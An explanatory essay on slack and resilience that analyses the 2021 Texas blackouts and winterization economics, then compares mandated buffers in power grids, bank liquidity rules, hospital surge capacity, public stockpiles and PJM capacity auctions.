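Texas has an energy-only market, which pays generators mainly for the power they deliver and makes no separate payment for being available. A plant that seldom runs has to recover its costs in the few hours when power is scarce, so prices must be allowed to rise very high. In 2021 the cap was $9,000 per megawatt-hour, roughly 300 times the usual price. The cap represented the value of lost load, which is the estimated cost to customers of each unit of electricity they want but don't get.

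A 100 MW plant that ran through 60 hours at the price cap would have taken in $54 million. Gas at Texas trading hubs rose from less than $10 per million British thermal units (BTU) to more than $400. If the plant burned 7 million BTU for each megawatt-hour and bought all its gas at $400, it would have spent about $17 million on fuel and had about $37 million left.

Cramton (2022), in *Fostering Resiliency with Good Market Design*, does the same calculation for a 1,000 MW plant running through all 103 hours of the crisis. It would have earned $927 million, about what such a plant costs to build. A plant that had sold its power in advance had just as much at stake, because if it failed, it would have had to buy replacement power at $9,000 per MWh. Cramton, an economist who sat on ERCOT's board until 2021, concludes that no market gives generators a stronger incentive to perform.

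So the market did pay for winterization, at least for a plant that had done it in time. But an owner has to spend the money years ahead and could not have been sure of earning the full $54 million. ERCOT's rules lowered the price cap to $2,000 once a hypothetical backup plant had earned $315,000 per megawatt, which takes 35 hours at $9,000. If gas had been cheap, that rule would have cut the 100 MW plant's earnings over its 60 hours to $36.5 million. But gas was so expensive that a clause tying the cap to the gas price would have raised the cap to nearly $18,000, and the state's Public Utility Commission held the price at $9,000.

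### Seventy-one years of weather

In *Profitability and investment risk of Texan power system winterization* (2021; final version in Nature Energy, 2022), Gruber, Gauster and colleagues tested whether winterizing would have been a good investment before the storm. They simulated the 2021 Texas grid under the weather of the previous 71 years. They estimated demand from temperature, and used the 2021 outages to estimate how cold it has to get before each kind of plant fails in large numbers.

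The simulation produced nine severe shortages, in 1951, 1962, 1963, 1979, 1982, 1983, 1985, 1989 and 2021. Together they lasted about 595 hours, or a little over 8 hours a year on average. At $9,000 per megawatt-hour, the electricity from each gigawatt (1,000 MW) that keeps running during these shortages is worth about $75 million a year on average.

Gruber and colleagues estimated that winterizing the first gigawatt of gas plants would bring in $1.06 billion in expected revenue over 30 years, with future income discounted at 5% a year. Winterizing the plants and the wells that supply them would cost about $450 million. Each further gigawatt would earn less because it would shorten the shortages, but the investment would still have been profitable up to the fifteenth. Wind and coal plants are cheaper to protect, and winterizing all of the wind and coal capacity that failed would have been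 profitable.

The revenue is very uneven, though. Gruber and colleagues drew 10,000 random 30-year sequences from their 71 years. Winterizing the first gigawatt of gas capacity lost money in 16% of them, and winterizing the tenth lost money in 36%. An owner who does nothing avoids that risk and leaves customers to suffer the effects of any blackout. In the published abstract, Gruber and colleagues describe this risk as "potentially explaining the under-investment". They also mention high discount rates and uncertainty about when plants fail. In an article for general readers, *Risk of winterization cost explains unpreparedness of Texan power system*, Gruber writes that risk may be the most important of several reasons, which is a weaker claim than the title makes.

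The true risk was probably higher than 16%. The random draws treat each year as independent, but five of the nine shortages fell between 1979 and 1989, and there were no more until 2021. An owner who winterized a gas plant in 1990 would have waited 31 years for a severe shortage, but a 30-year sequence without one came up in only 1.2% of the draws. The model also applies a price of $9,000 to every hour of shortage, although eight of the nine shortages lasted longer than the 35 hours after which the price cap could fall.

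Two facts count against risk as the main explanation. First, by the study's own figures, winterizing offered wind farms the largest gain at the lowest risk, yet their turbines were among the first equipment to freeze. Second, winterizing reduces risk for a plant that has sold its power in advance, because a breakdown could cost it as much as running would have earned. King and colleagues list generators whose equipment failed among the storm's financial losers. Some owners may have discounted that danger because a company can lose no more than it has, and many companies did default on what they owed ERCOT.

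A simpler explanation is that owners thought their plants were ready. Across the region, 81% of outages caused by freezing happened at temperatures above the minimum the plants were rated for. These ratings often ignored wind and freezing rain. An owner who believes the rating sees no reason to spend more, whatever the price cap. None of these studies asked owners how they decided, so we can't tell how many calculated that spending more wasn't worth it and how many never did the calculation.

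### Why owners could not sell the risk

If risk kept owners from winterizing, they could in principle have sold that risk. Suppose a company that retails power to households pays a plant $50 million a year per gigawatt, and in return the plant supplies power at an ordinary price during shortages. This protects the retailer from shortage prices that could bankrupt it. The plant gives up an average of $75 million a year, most of which it would have earned in a few severe winters. In exchange, it gets a steady income that covers winterizing, which costs about $29 million a year when spread over 30 years at 5%.

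Mays, Craig and colleagues argue that such contracts are too scarce. To explain the Texas blackouts, they assume only that investors dislike risk and can't trade all of it away, which leads a decentralized market to invest too little in resilience. Shu and Mays (2022) argue in *Beyond capacity* that an efficient market would contain many kinds of contract, suited to different appetites for risk.

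*Hedging and Tail Risk in Electricity Markets* (2024) suggests why generators are reluctant to sell protection against high prices. Extreme conditions tend to coincide, so a plant that promises power in a freeze may have to buy gas when it is most expensive. Generators may therefore demand several times the protection's average value. Buyers could also have been more careful. King and colleagues found that some retailers and local utilities had too little of this protection.

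This theory fits Texas well, but it can't fully explain why plants were unprepared for the cold. In the neighboring Southwest Power Pool, where most plants belong to utilities with regulated rates, 15% of generating units had no winterization plan, compared with 7% in ERCOT (although ERCOT's were larger). The Power Pool's plants also failed in large numbers, with an average of 20,000 MW unavailable for four days. It needed only about four hours of blackouts because it could import power from farther east. ERCOT's links to other grids can carry little more than 1,000 MW.

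### Frozen gas and missing paperwork

Another explanation is that the gas industry was to blame. A separate agency, the Texas Railroad Commission, regulates that industry. Gas production in Texas fell by almost 45% as wells and equipment froze or lost power. Producers who kept operating made windfall profits. Many who failed to deliver gas they had sold in advance avoided paying compensation by claiming force majeure, a legal excuse for events beyond their control. A power plant that failed to deliver electricity it had sold in advance had to buy replacement power at $9,000 per megawatt-hour, so gas producers had less to lose from a freeze than power plants did. Many power plants had also bought gas on terms that did not guarantee delivery.

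In *The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021*, Hartley, Medlock and Hung attribute about a third of the capacity that gas plants lost, or 6,500 MW, to fuel shortages. The power shortage averaged about 10,000 MW and peaked at 20,000 MW. A perfect gas supply might therefore have removed up to two-thirds of the average shortage, but blackouts would still have been necessary at the worst times. Cramton's claim that the plant failures were "mostly from lack of natural gas" is too strong given these figures.

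The gas shortage was partly due to missing paperwork. When utilities have to cut power, they spare customers registered as critical, such as hospitals. Many gas compressors and processing plants had never registered, so the blackouts cut off sites that fed the power plants, which caused more blackouts. King and colleagues also found 67 electricity meters in the fuel supply chain whose owners had volunteered to lose power in an emergency. The registration form that ERCOT posted a month after the storm is two pages long. The power-line company Oncor had 35 gas sites on its critical list before the storm and added 168 afterward.

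This mistake made the crisis worse but did not start it. Suppliers were cutting gas deliveries to power plants by 10 February, and at least 4,000 MW of gas plants lacked fuel before the first blackout. Another 12,368 MW of gas capacity failed in the 12 hours after ERCOT declared its highest level of emergency. Those were also some of the coldest hours, so the power cuts can't account for all of the later failures.

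Researchers disagree about how much the power cuts reduced the supply of gas to power plants. Hartley and colleagues calculate that gas in underground storage could have replaced all the lost production, and infer that a lack of power kept it from reaching the plants. King and colleagues report that storage sites were already releasing gas at their maximum rate. The daily withdrawal figures that could settle the disagreement are not public.

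### Wind and solar

King and colleagues estimate that the power lost to frozen wind turbines fell from 9,070 MW at noon on 14 February to 5,020 MW a day later, while the blackouts grew. Their estimate is based on what the stopped turbines could have produced in the wind that was actually blowing. The best evidence for blaming the state's reliance on renewable power is that 22,677 MW of wind capacity was out of action just before 1 a.m. on 15 February, compared with 5,518 MW of gas. But the wind figure counts every turbine as if it would otherwise have run at full output, and ERCOT had planned on only about 7,000 MW of wind power in an ordinary winter and 1,800 MW in a calm one.

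Lo Prete and Blumsack (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability of bulk power systems*, compare the worst of the shortage with ERCOT's most extreme winter scenario. Wind output was 2,830 MW lower than in the scenario. Unplanned outages at gas, coal and nuclear plants exceeded the scenario's 9,879 MW by about 15,000 MW. ERCOT expected almost no solar output in winter, so solar hardly affects the comparison.

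Hartley and colleagues give wind a larger role in the blackouts. They argue that its early failures used up the grid's spare capacity, leaving none for when the gas plants failed. They calculate that some blackouts would have been necessary even if no plant had failed after 14 February. This is a fair criticism of a grid that depended on gas plants to make up for missing wind, without checks that those plants worked in the cold.

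### Objectives, information and software

Some of the causes were faults in the objectives firms faced. Dividing $130 billion of damage by the electricity customers went without gives about $87,000 per megawatt-hour, nearly ten times the cap on the market price. That figure is probably too high, since it uses the top estimate of the damage. But a plant owner who weighed only the market price still ignored most of the harm, and gas producers who could plead force majeure ignored even more.

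Other failures, including the wrong temperature ratings and the unregistered gas sites, came from inaccurate or missing information. ERCOT based its worst case on the 2011 storm, when the temperature in Dallas fell to 13°F. It fell to −2°F in 2021. ERCOT's scenario put peak demand at 67,208 MW, but demand would have reached about 76,800 MW without the blackouts. Planners also treated very low wind and mass failures at other plants as separate scenarios. Lo Prete and Blumsack add that the industry usually assumes plants fail independently. For three plants that each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing all three is 1 in 1,000 if they fail independently, but 1 in 10 if the same cold stops all three.

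The neglected advice of 2011 fits neither description. Owners knew about it, and nobody made them follow it.

Optimization software did not cause the blackouts. Every five minutes, ERCOT solves a linear program that finds the best mix of the plants on offer, given the limits of the grid. The program does not control whether owners insulate their pipes, and in February 2021 it had too few working plants to choose from. The nearest thing to a software fault was in the pricing, and it arose only after the plants had failed. The pricing did not count disconnected customers as demand, so the price could have fallen during the blackout if the commission had not ordered otherwise.

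Vardi could reply that the owners were optimizing, with or without a computer, when they saved money on winterizing. But Gruber's results suggest that they optimized badly. A program that maximized expected profit using all 71 years of weather data would have selected about 15 gigawatts of gas plants for winterizing, along with all the wind and coal capacity that failed. With only the weather from 1990 to 2020, the same program would have found no severe shortage and selected nothing, so the length of the record mattered more in this case than how hard anyone optimized.

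### The Texas reforms

In June 2021 a new law, Senate Bill 3, required power plants to meet minimum standards for cold weather or face penalties. It also covered gas facilities that the state considers critical, and required officials to map the sites that power plants depend on. Gruber and colleagues criticized the law for leaving a committee to decide which gas facilities had to winterize, because gas failures did the most damage in their simulation.

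In August 2021, FERC approved a standard requiring generators to have cold-weather plans, according to S&P Global (2021). The federal inquiry later recommended further measures, including retrofits of existing plants and a way for owners to recover the cost.

Texas also cut the price cap from $9,000 to $5,000 and changed the rules so that prices start rising earlier as reserves run down. The 100 MW plant would now take in $30 million over 60 hours at the cap instead of $54 million. In Gruber's calculations, raising the discount rate from 5% to 10% cuts the revenue from winterizing by 39% and leaves only 7 gigawatts of gas worth winterizing, instead of 15. The new cap would cut revenue by 44%, so it should leave fewer than 7. The lower cap protects customers and retailers from ruinous bills, but Texas now relies on the weatherization rule to get plants to winterize, as high prices used to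 do, at least in theory.

In 2023 Texas voters approved a fund that offers low-interest state loans to companies building new plants that can generate power whenever it is needed. These plants could help as demand grows, but they would have done little in 2021 unless they worked in the cold, because Texas already had enough plants to meet demand and nearly half of its capacity was offline.

Winter Storm Fern tested the reforms in January 2026. Gas and coal outages came to about 10,000 MW, less than a third of the 2021 figure, according to The Cannon Online's *Forecasting the Future of the ERCOT Grid, Part 1*, which credits the weatherization rules. The article argues for building more gas, coal and nuclear plants, so its account of how such plants performed may favor them. The improvement is large enough that the rules probably contributed to it. But ERCOT expects to lose 10,000 MW in a typical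 winter storm, and a repeat of 2021 would be a much harder test.

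## Do rules that force firms to hold slack work?

Texas requires power plants to prepare for the cold, but other regulators go further and set the amount of slack an industry must hold. Schneier favors such rules because they apply to every competitor. Power grids and banks have had them for years, while US hospitals have mostly been required to plan.

### Electricity reserve margins

A reserve margin is a region's capacity beyond its expected peak demand, as a share of that peak. A region with 115 units of capacity and an expected peak of 100 has a margin of 15%. In much of North America, though not in Texas, companies that sell power must own or buy enough capacity to reach a set margin, often through capacity auctions.

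The required margin usually comes from the one-day-in-ten-years standard, which allows a capacity shortage on about one day per decade. In 1947, the engineer Giuseppe Calabrese published a way to calculate the chance of a shortage, and utilities later settled on one day in ten years as a rule of thumb.

Suppose a region has 23 plants of 5 units each, and each plant has a 5% chance of being out of service. Demand reaches 100 units on four days a year and is far lower on the others. A shortage occurs only if at least four plants are out on one of those four days. If plants fail independently, the chance of this is 2.6% on each day, or about 0.1 days of shortage a year, so a margin of 15% just meets the standard.

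If a freeze raises each plant's chance of failing to 20%, the chance of a shortage on a peak day is about 70%, though the reserve margin is still 15%. Texas had the same problem in 2021. NERC now also considers whether plants will have the fuel, wind or sun to run.

### Margins in 2026

FERC's *Summer 2026 Assessment* (2026) forecast adequate reserves across North America in normal conditions, with possible shortfalls in New England, western Texas and the Northwest in extreme ones. The number of regions at elevated risk had fallen from six to three in a year, according to Foley & Lardner's *The power grid passed its report card but read the fine print* (2026). PJM, which runs the largest US grid, expected a reserve margin of about 26%, above the 18.6% it needed to meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard.

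NRECA (2026), the association of electric cooperatives, reports that the grid had added about 58 gigawatts of new resources since the previous summer. Peak demand rose by just over 11 gigawatts, according to a NERC report quoted by NAES (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because solar panels provide no power on a dark winter morning.

The longer forecast is worse. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) finds that 13 of 23 areas face challenges meeting demand over the next ten years, largely because data centers are raising demand faster than companies are adding plants and power lines. NERC expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 gigawatts over the decade, up from the 132 gigawatts it expected a year earlier (Power Magazine, 2026).

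Some of that demand may never arrive. Utility Dive reports that PJM trimmed its forecast in January, partly because it had begun vetting data-center projects more strictly. NERC's two forecasts differ by 92 gigawatts. Plants to supply that much would cost about $85 billion at the building cost in Cramton's Texas calculation, and customers would pay for them whether or not the data centers opened. If regulators plan for the lower forecast and the higher one is right, the shortage could be far larger than any reserve margin was meant to cover.

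### Does the standard buy too much?

Critics of the one-day-in-ten-years standard say it makes customers pay for more capacity than they would choose. Suppose a spare plant costs $100,000 a year per megawatt and each shortage lasts five hours. Under the standard, an extra megawatt would prevent an average of half a megawatt-hour of blackouts a year. It would be worth its cost only if customers lost at least $200,000 for each megawatt-hour of blackout. That is more than twice the $87,000 implied by the highest estimate of the damage in Texas.

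This objection is strong if plants fail independently. But Gruber's simulation of Texas has about 8 hours of severe shortage a year, and an extra megawatt that worked throughout those hours would pay for itself if avoiding the shortage were worth about $12,000 per megawatt-hour. So a region can buy more capacity than it needs for ordinary breakdowns and still have too little that works in a freeze, and raising the margin would do little to fix the shortage in a freeze.

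### Liquid assets in banks

Banks hold slack as liquid assets, such as government bonds and deposits at the central bank, which they can quickly turn into cash when depositors withdraw money. In the 1950s, liquid assets made up about 30% of British clearing banks' assets. By 2007 the figure was about 1%, according to Goodhart (2007), in *Liquidity Risk Management*. The Basel Committee, through which bank supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, tried to negotiate a liquidity rule in the 1980s but failed.

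The committee tried again after the 2008 crisis and introduced the liquidity coverage ratio in 2013. The ratio divides a bank's liquid assets by the net cash it would lose over 30 days of stress. It should be at least 100%, so a bank that would lose 100 in such a month should hold at least 100 in liquid assets.

Banks hold more liquid assets than they used to. A decade after the financial crisis began, liquid assets made up 17.2% of the major UK banks' total assets, more than double the 2007 level (Saporta (2022), *Capital and (for a change) Liquidity Buffers*, a Bank of England speech). Large international banks had an average liquidity coverage ratio of 135% in June 2025, and none was below 100% (Basel Committee, *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025*). At large euro-area banks, the ratio was 154% in early 2026 (ECB (2026)).

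The extra slack also saves banks some money. *Liquidity regulation and bank funding costs* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Zhou, 2026) finds that liquidity regulation lowers what banks pay to borrow from large investors, presumably because lenders see less risk of a run.

### The last taxi

It is harder to establish whether banks can use these assets in a crisis. Goodhart tells of a traveler who reaches a railway station late at night and finds one taxi waiting. The driver refuses to take the traveler because a local bylaw requires a taxi to be at the station at all times. Goodhart concludes that a bank cannot truly use liquidity it is required to hold.

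Saporta points out that the rule lets a bank's liquidity ratio fall below 100% under stress, with no automatic penalty and no fixed deadline for recovery. In 2020 regulators told banks to use their liquid assets even if that took them well below 100%. Yet some UK banks cut lending or declined to renew funding, and internationally, ratios were higher at the end of the year than at the start. In a Bank of England stress test, banks indicated that they would cut lending to households and businesses to stay above 100%.

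Banks are cautious because they don't know how supervisors will react, how long the stress will last, or whether investors will take a falling ratio as a sign of trouble. The first bank to fall below 100% could set off the run that the assets were supposed to prevent.

In *The Last Taxi*, Darst, Gurrieri and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on US lending in March 2020, when companies rushed to draw on their credit lines. They compared what the same company borrowed from different banks, which removes differences in how much each company needed. Companies with large unused credit lines borrowed about 10% more from banks well above their required minimum than from banks closer to it. A bank's total liquidity made no such difference once they accounted for its distance from the minimum.

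This is what the taxi story predicts, but the evidence is not strong. Chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in ten, and the gap was no longer statistically clear when the companies' available credit was measured another way. The extra lending was also small (roughly $200,000 per relationship), went to financially healthy companies, and had disappeared by the second quarter.

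Evidence from an earlier period is more encouraging. *Like Taxi Drivers Disappearing in the Rain* (Carlson and Rieder, 2026) studies New York banks between 1890 and 1913, which also had to hold minimum reserves. In preliminary results, the banks' liquidity ratios fell by about 2 percentage points in times of stress. In normal times, banks near the minimum were more reluctant to let their reserves fall. A minimum therefore doesn't always freeze reserves completely, though the rules of the time were vague about whether banks could use them.

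### Can a mandate leave less usable slack?

A mandate may replace slack that firms would have held anyway. Suppose a bank would choose to hold 8 units of liquid assets. A rule then requires 10, and the bank holds 12 to stay above the minimum. If the bank will never go below 10, it can use only 2 units in a crisis instead of 8, even though its total has risen by half.

Something like this could have happened in Britain. If UK banks were at the international average of 135% and refused to go below 100%, they could use about a quarter of their liquid assets, or 4.5% of total assets. In 2007 they held liquid assets worth up to 8.6% of total assets, none of which were subject to this rule. The comparison is rough, but it shows that a large rise in banks' liquid assets doesn't guarantee a rise in the amount they will use.

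The best defense of the rule is that a reserve can work without anyone using it. Darst and colleagues describe a theory by Douglas Diamond and Anil Kashyap in which depositors run because they expect others to run. If they can see that the bank always keeps enough cash, they have no reason to run. Such a reserve would help prevent runs but would not keep companies supplied with credit in a crisis.

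Regulators can make a buffer easier to use by lowering the requirement themselves. One capital requirement for banks works this way, and Saporta reports that cutting it in 2020 supported lending. Goodhart preferred general principles to fixed ratios, and thought that any fixed ratio should come with penalties that rise gradually as a bank falls further below it.

Reserve margins for electricity largely avoid the last-taxi problem, in which the rule requiring a reserve also prevents its use. They require companies to have plants available, not to keep them idle, so the operator can run every available plant on a hot afternoon.

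### The bank failures of 2023

The liquidity rule didn't apply to Silicon Valley Bank when it failed in March 2023. Darst and colleagues explain that in 2019 US regulators exempted banks below a certain size unless they relied heavily on short-term funding from large investors. The Federal Reserve later estimated that in December 2022 the bank held about 9% less in liquid assets than the full rule would have required.

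Silicon Valley Bank did not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, and meeting it might not have saved the bank. The ratio assumes that money leaves over 30 days, but depositors withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, on 9 March 2023 and tried to take out another $100 billion the next day. Credit Suisse, which did have to meet the ratio, reported an average of 144% for the end of 2022 and needed a rescue three months later.

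The failures also showed that a bank can't always sell securities fast enough to pay depositors, a lesson Travis Hill, chair of the US deposit insurer, drew from Silicon Valley Bank (Ni, 2026, *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*). Banks can instead borrow against their securities at the Federal Reserve's discount window, but many avoid it because borrowing there makes them look weak. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed letting banks count some of this borrowing capacity toward the ratio, up to a cap, the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in March. In October, *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window* (Bautzer, 2026) described the change as close.

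If the cap were 20% of outflows, a bank that expects to lose 100 could hold 80 in liquid assets and rely on the Federal Reserve for the rest. Jeffrey Lacker, a former head of the Richmond Federal Reserve, says it is "unwise" to count this borrowing capacity (Koroes (2026), in *Former Richmond Fed chief to oppose discount window reform*). Goodhart compared banks that rely on the central bank to people who build houses on a flood plain because they expect lifeboats. The reform could get cash to a bank faster in a run, but it would also replace some of the bank's own slack with a promise of public lending, the opposite of what Farhi and Tirole recommend.

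### Hospital surge capacity

Surge capacity is a hospital's ability to treat many more patients than usual at short notice. Since 2016, US Medicare rules have required hospitals to write and practice emergency plans, but not to keep a set number of beds empty. Starting in 2012, a federal grant program asked groups of hospitals to show that they could free 20% of their staffed beds within four hours, mainly by moving or discharging the least sick patients.

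A target for how quickly hospitals can free beds has an advantage over a rule that they keep beds empty, because patients can use the beds until an emergency comes. The target works well for a train crash, but in a long epidemic a hospital soon runs out of patients who are well enough to leave.

US hospitals were about 64% full in the decade before the pandemic and about 75% full afterward, according to UCLA Health's *U.S. facing critical hospital bed shortage by 2032, UCLA research suggests*. The number of patients hardly changed, at around 510,000 a day (epocrates' summary of the research). But the number of staffed beds fell from 802,000 to 674,000 (Healthcare Dive), so the number of spare staffed beds fell by more than 40%, from about 290,000 to 165,000.

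The study counts only beds that have staff. If a nurse can look after five patients, a ward with 100 beds needs 20 nurses on each shift. With 16 nurses, it can treat only 80 patients. Under a rule that counted all beds, the ward would still have 100, and the hospital could comply by buying more beds without being able to treat more patients. The number of staffed beds can also drop suddenly in an epidemic, when nurses fall ill too.

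Measuring hospitals in the same way as power grids, as spare capacity over normal use, makes the three kinds of slack easier to compare.

| | Slack required | Recent level |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (PJM) | 18.6% above peak demand | About 26%, summer 2026 |
| Large banks | Liquid assets of at least 100% of 30-day outflows | 135%, June 2025 |
| US hospitals | No national minimum | 32% above the average number of patients, down from 57% before the pandemic |

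A rule could have protected only some of the slack that hospitals lost. It might have stopped some owners from cutting staff the way private-equity firms did at the hospitals they bought. But it could not have supplied nurses to replace those who had left the profession, and a hospital that couldn't hire enough nurses might have complied by turning patients away.

A single occupancy limit for all hospitals would also suit some of them badly. Experts treat 85% occupancy as the sign of a national shortage, and the US could reach it by 2032. If patients arrive independently, a 100-bed hospital that averages 85 patients will need more than 100 beds on about one day in 20, while a 20-bed hospital that averages 17 will need more than 20 beds on about one day in five. The small hospital therefore needs proportionally more slack, or a nearby hospital with spare beds.

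### Public stockpiles

Governments can also hold slack themselves. In 1938 the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that competition gives firms too little reason to store surplus materials. A firm that stores them pays for warehousing and interest, and risks a fall in price, while much of the benefit of steady supplies goes to others. Keynes proposed that the British government offer producers in the Empire free or very cheap storage, so that stocks would be available in a shortage or war.

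A shared stock can be much cheaper than separate ones. Suppose ten utilities each face a 2% yearly chance of a storm that destroys ten transformers. If each utility held ten spares, the total cost would be 100 a year at the earlier price of 1 per spare. A shared stock of ten would cost 10 and would fall short only if storms hit two or more utilities in the same year. The chance of that is about 1.6% if the storms are independent, but much higher if one hurricane can hit several utilities.

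But public stocks can discourage private ones. The buffered firm could pay for its buffer only if the price rose by 50 in a shock year. If the government sells from its stock and holds the increase to 25, the firm will recover only half the cost of its buffer and stop keeping it. The government then has to replace that slack as well as add its own. It could promise to sell only once the price had risen by more than 50, but voters would press it to sell sooner.

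Governments also neglect slack that nobody has needed lately. The US government gave out about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid arrived. No competitor or shareholder had pushed it to run down its stock. Replacing the masks would have taken money from other programs every year, for a benefit nobody would see until the next pandemic.

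## Can capacity markets, insurance and contracts pay for resilience?

Regulators can require a reserve margin, but someone has to pay for plants that hardly run. Suppose a standby plant costs $100,000 a year per megawatt to own, plus $100 in fuel for each megawatt-hour it generates. It runs only in shortages, which total five hours in an average year, so it needs a price of $20,100 per megawatt-hour to break even. If customers lose $30,000 for each megawatt-hour they go without, the plant is worth having, because each megawatt saves them $150,000 a year and costs $100,500.

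Regulators rarely allow such a high price. With a cap of $5,000, the plant earns $24,500 a year after paying for fuel, so nobody builds it. Economists call the $75,500 shortfall "missing money". Electricity markets generally cap prices well below the value of lost load, largely for political reasons, according to an article for the Cato Institute. Texas set an unusually high cap to avoid the problem, then lowered it after the 2021 storm.

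A capacity market supplies the missing money by paying generators in advance for promising to be available. The standby plant would need about $207 per megawatt per day.

### How a capacity auction works

PJM normally holds its auction about three years before the year it needs the capacity, though the latest auctions were held closer to that year. It first draws a demand curve, which sets the most it will pay for each amount of capacity. Generators then offer capacity at the lowest price they would accept, and PJM takes the cheapest offers until the next one costs more than the curve allows. Every plant it accepts gets the same price, roughly that of the last accepted offer, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026) describes.

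Suppose a small grid has a capacity target of 100 MW. The operator will pay up to $200 per megawatt-day at the target, $10 less for each megawatt above it and $10 more for each megawatt below. Existing plants offer 80 MW at $50 or less and another 30 MW at $120, and a developer offers a new 10 MW plant at $250. A new data center then raises the target to 120 MW.

| | Capacity bought | Price per MW-day | Daily bill |
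|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | 108 MW | $120 | $12,960 |
| With the data center | 115 MW | $250 | $28,750 |
| With the data center and a price cap of $200 | 110 MW | $200 | $22,000 |

The data center raises the target by a fifth but more than doubles the bill, because the existing plants also get the new price. If all customers share the bill in proportion to their needs, the original ones pay about $24,000 a day, up from $13,000, for the same service. The cap saves them money, but the developer doesn't build the new plant.

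A plant that sells capacity has to deliver when the operator declares an emergency. If it fails, it pays a penalty, which goes to plants that delivered more than they promised.

### PJM's prices since 2024

PJM's real auctions have followed the same pattern. The prices and margins come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| Auction | Year starting June | Price per MW-day | Total bill | Target margin | Margin bought |
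|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| July 2024 | 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| July 2025 | 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| December 2025 | 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| July 2026 | 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.7% |

The forecast peak rose by 5,250 MW before the December 2025 auction, and PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 MW of that to data centers. Joseph Bowring, whose firm monitors the market independently, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions.

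Higher prices have brought in little new capacity so far. In July 2026, new and upgraded plants supplied 525 MW, or 0.4% of the capacity that PJM bought. The region's total installed supply has grown by about 3% since the first high-priced auction, but that only returns it to its level in the last low-priced auction.

Removing the price cap would not have fixed this quickly. When PJM simulated the July auction without the cap, the bill rose by $13.3 billion but the auction bought only 77 MW more. Developers can't build much in two years, so a higher price mostly increases payments to existing plants. The simulation is little guide to the longer run, because it uses the offers that sellers made under the cap. PJM accepts that a cap can reduce investment.

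Investors also have reasons to wait. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) attributes their hesitation to uncertainty about data-center growth and PJM's own reforms. A plant may last for decades, but each auction sets the price for only one year. One analyst told Utility Dive that the market was heading for an "intervention doom loop", in which each attempt to hold down prices makes the next intervention necessary.

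PJM therefore planned a separate "backstop" purchase of 6,800 MW. The American Public Power Association reports that the purchase would offer contracts of up to 15 years, at an average price of at most $555 per megawatt-day. Longer contracts deal with the investors' problem but move the risk to customers. At the maximum price, 6,800 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, whether or not the data centers opened.

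That risk turned out to be real. By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from large users so much that the purchase might shrink to 630 MW, according to analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Most of the shortage PJM had planned to fix may never have existed.

### Who should pay

In January 2026, the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states called for new data centers to pay for the backstop unless they bring their own capacity or agree to use less power in an emergency. Their statement, quoted in comments published by PJM (2026), asks PJM to charge the companies that supply those data centers.

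PJM can charge electricity suppliers but has no authority over what each customer pays. In July, PJM's board (2026) proposed to divide costs as each state chose or, if a state made no choice, by suppliers' peak demand and forecast growth. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). The Department of Energy also urges that large users pay for the plants they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

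Another option is to cut power first to large users that haven't brought their own capacity. FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to do this, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory.

PJM's board has also decided to leave new large users out of the demand curve from the year starting June 2029 (PJM, 2026). In the small grid, this would bring the price back to $120. But if the data center still connected without its own supply, the grid would be 12 MW short of its 120 MW target, and everyone would share the greater risk of a blackout.

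### Winter Storm Elliott

Before Winter Storm Elliott hit in December 2022, PJM had bought enough commitments from generators to give it a reserve margin of 19.9% for that year, well above its target of 14.9%. Close to a quarter of its generating capacity still failed during the storm, and most of the failed plants were gas-fired.

According to the Cato Institute article, PJM's formula produced nearly $1.8 billion in penalties. This was almost half of the $3.9 billion the auction had paid for the whole year. Generators disputed the penalties, and a settlement later cut them by about a third.

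Even when penalties are large, a plant's owner can profit from promising capacity that the plant can't deliver in an emergency. Suppose a 100 MW plant always fails in severe storms, which come once in ten years and last 20 hours, and the penalty is $3,000 for each megawatt-hour it fails to deliver. The owner pays $6 million per storm, an average of $0.6 million a year. At $50 per megawatt-day, the auction price for the year of Winter Storm Elliott, the owner earns $1.8 million a year for the promise and keeps an average of two-thirds after penalties. At $325, the owner keeps 95%. Higher capacity prices can therefore make unreliable plants more profitable unless the penalty rises too.

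The owner also can't pay more than it has, so a company with one plant and a lot of debt may not pay the full penalty.

PJM has since begun counting each plant according to how much it expects the plant to contribute when the grid is most at risk, beginning with the auction for 2025. Generation and demand reductions offered in that auction counted for about 79% of their rated capacity, down from about 97% in the auction for 2024, though part of the drop may come from a different mix of plants.

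An advantage of this discount over a penalty is that an unreliable plant loses income every year instead of only after a storm. But PJM has to estimate the discount in advance, from a record with few severe storms. PJM bought about 3,700 MW more in July 2026 than in the previous auction, mainly because it had raised its estimates of how dependable plants were and because fewer plants stayed out of the auction. If those estimates are too high, the real increase in capacity is smaller.

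### Paying after the event

In 2023, Texas lawmakers authorized a different design, a performance credit market, in which generators make no promise in advance. After each year, the operator pays them for the power they supplied in the hours of highest demand, perhaps the top 60. The Cato Institute article favors this over a traditional capacity market because it needs no penalties and no forecast of demand three years ahead.

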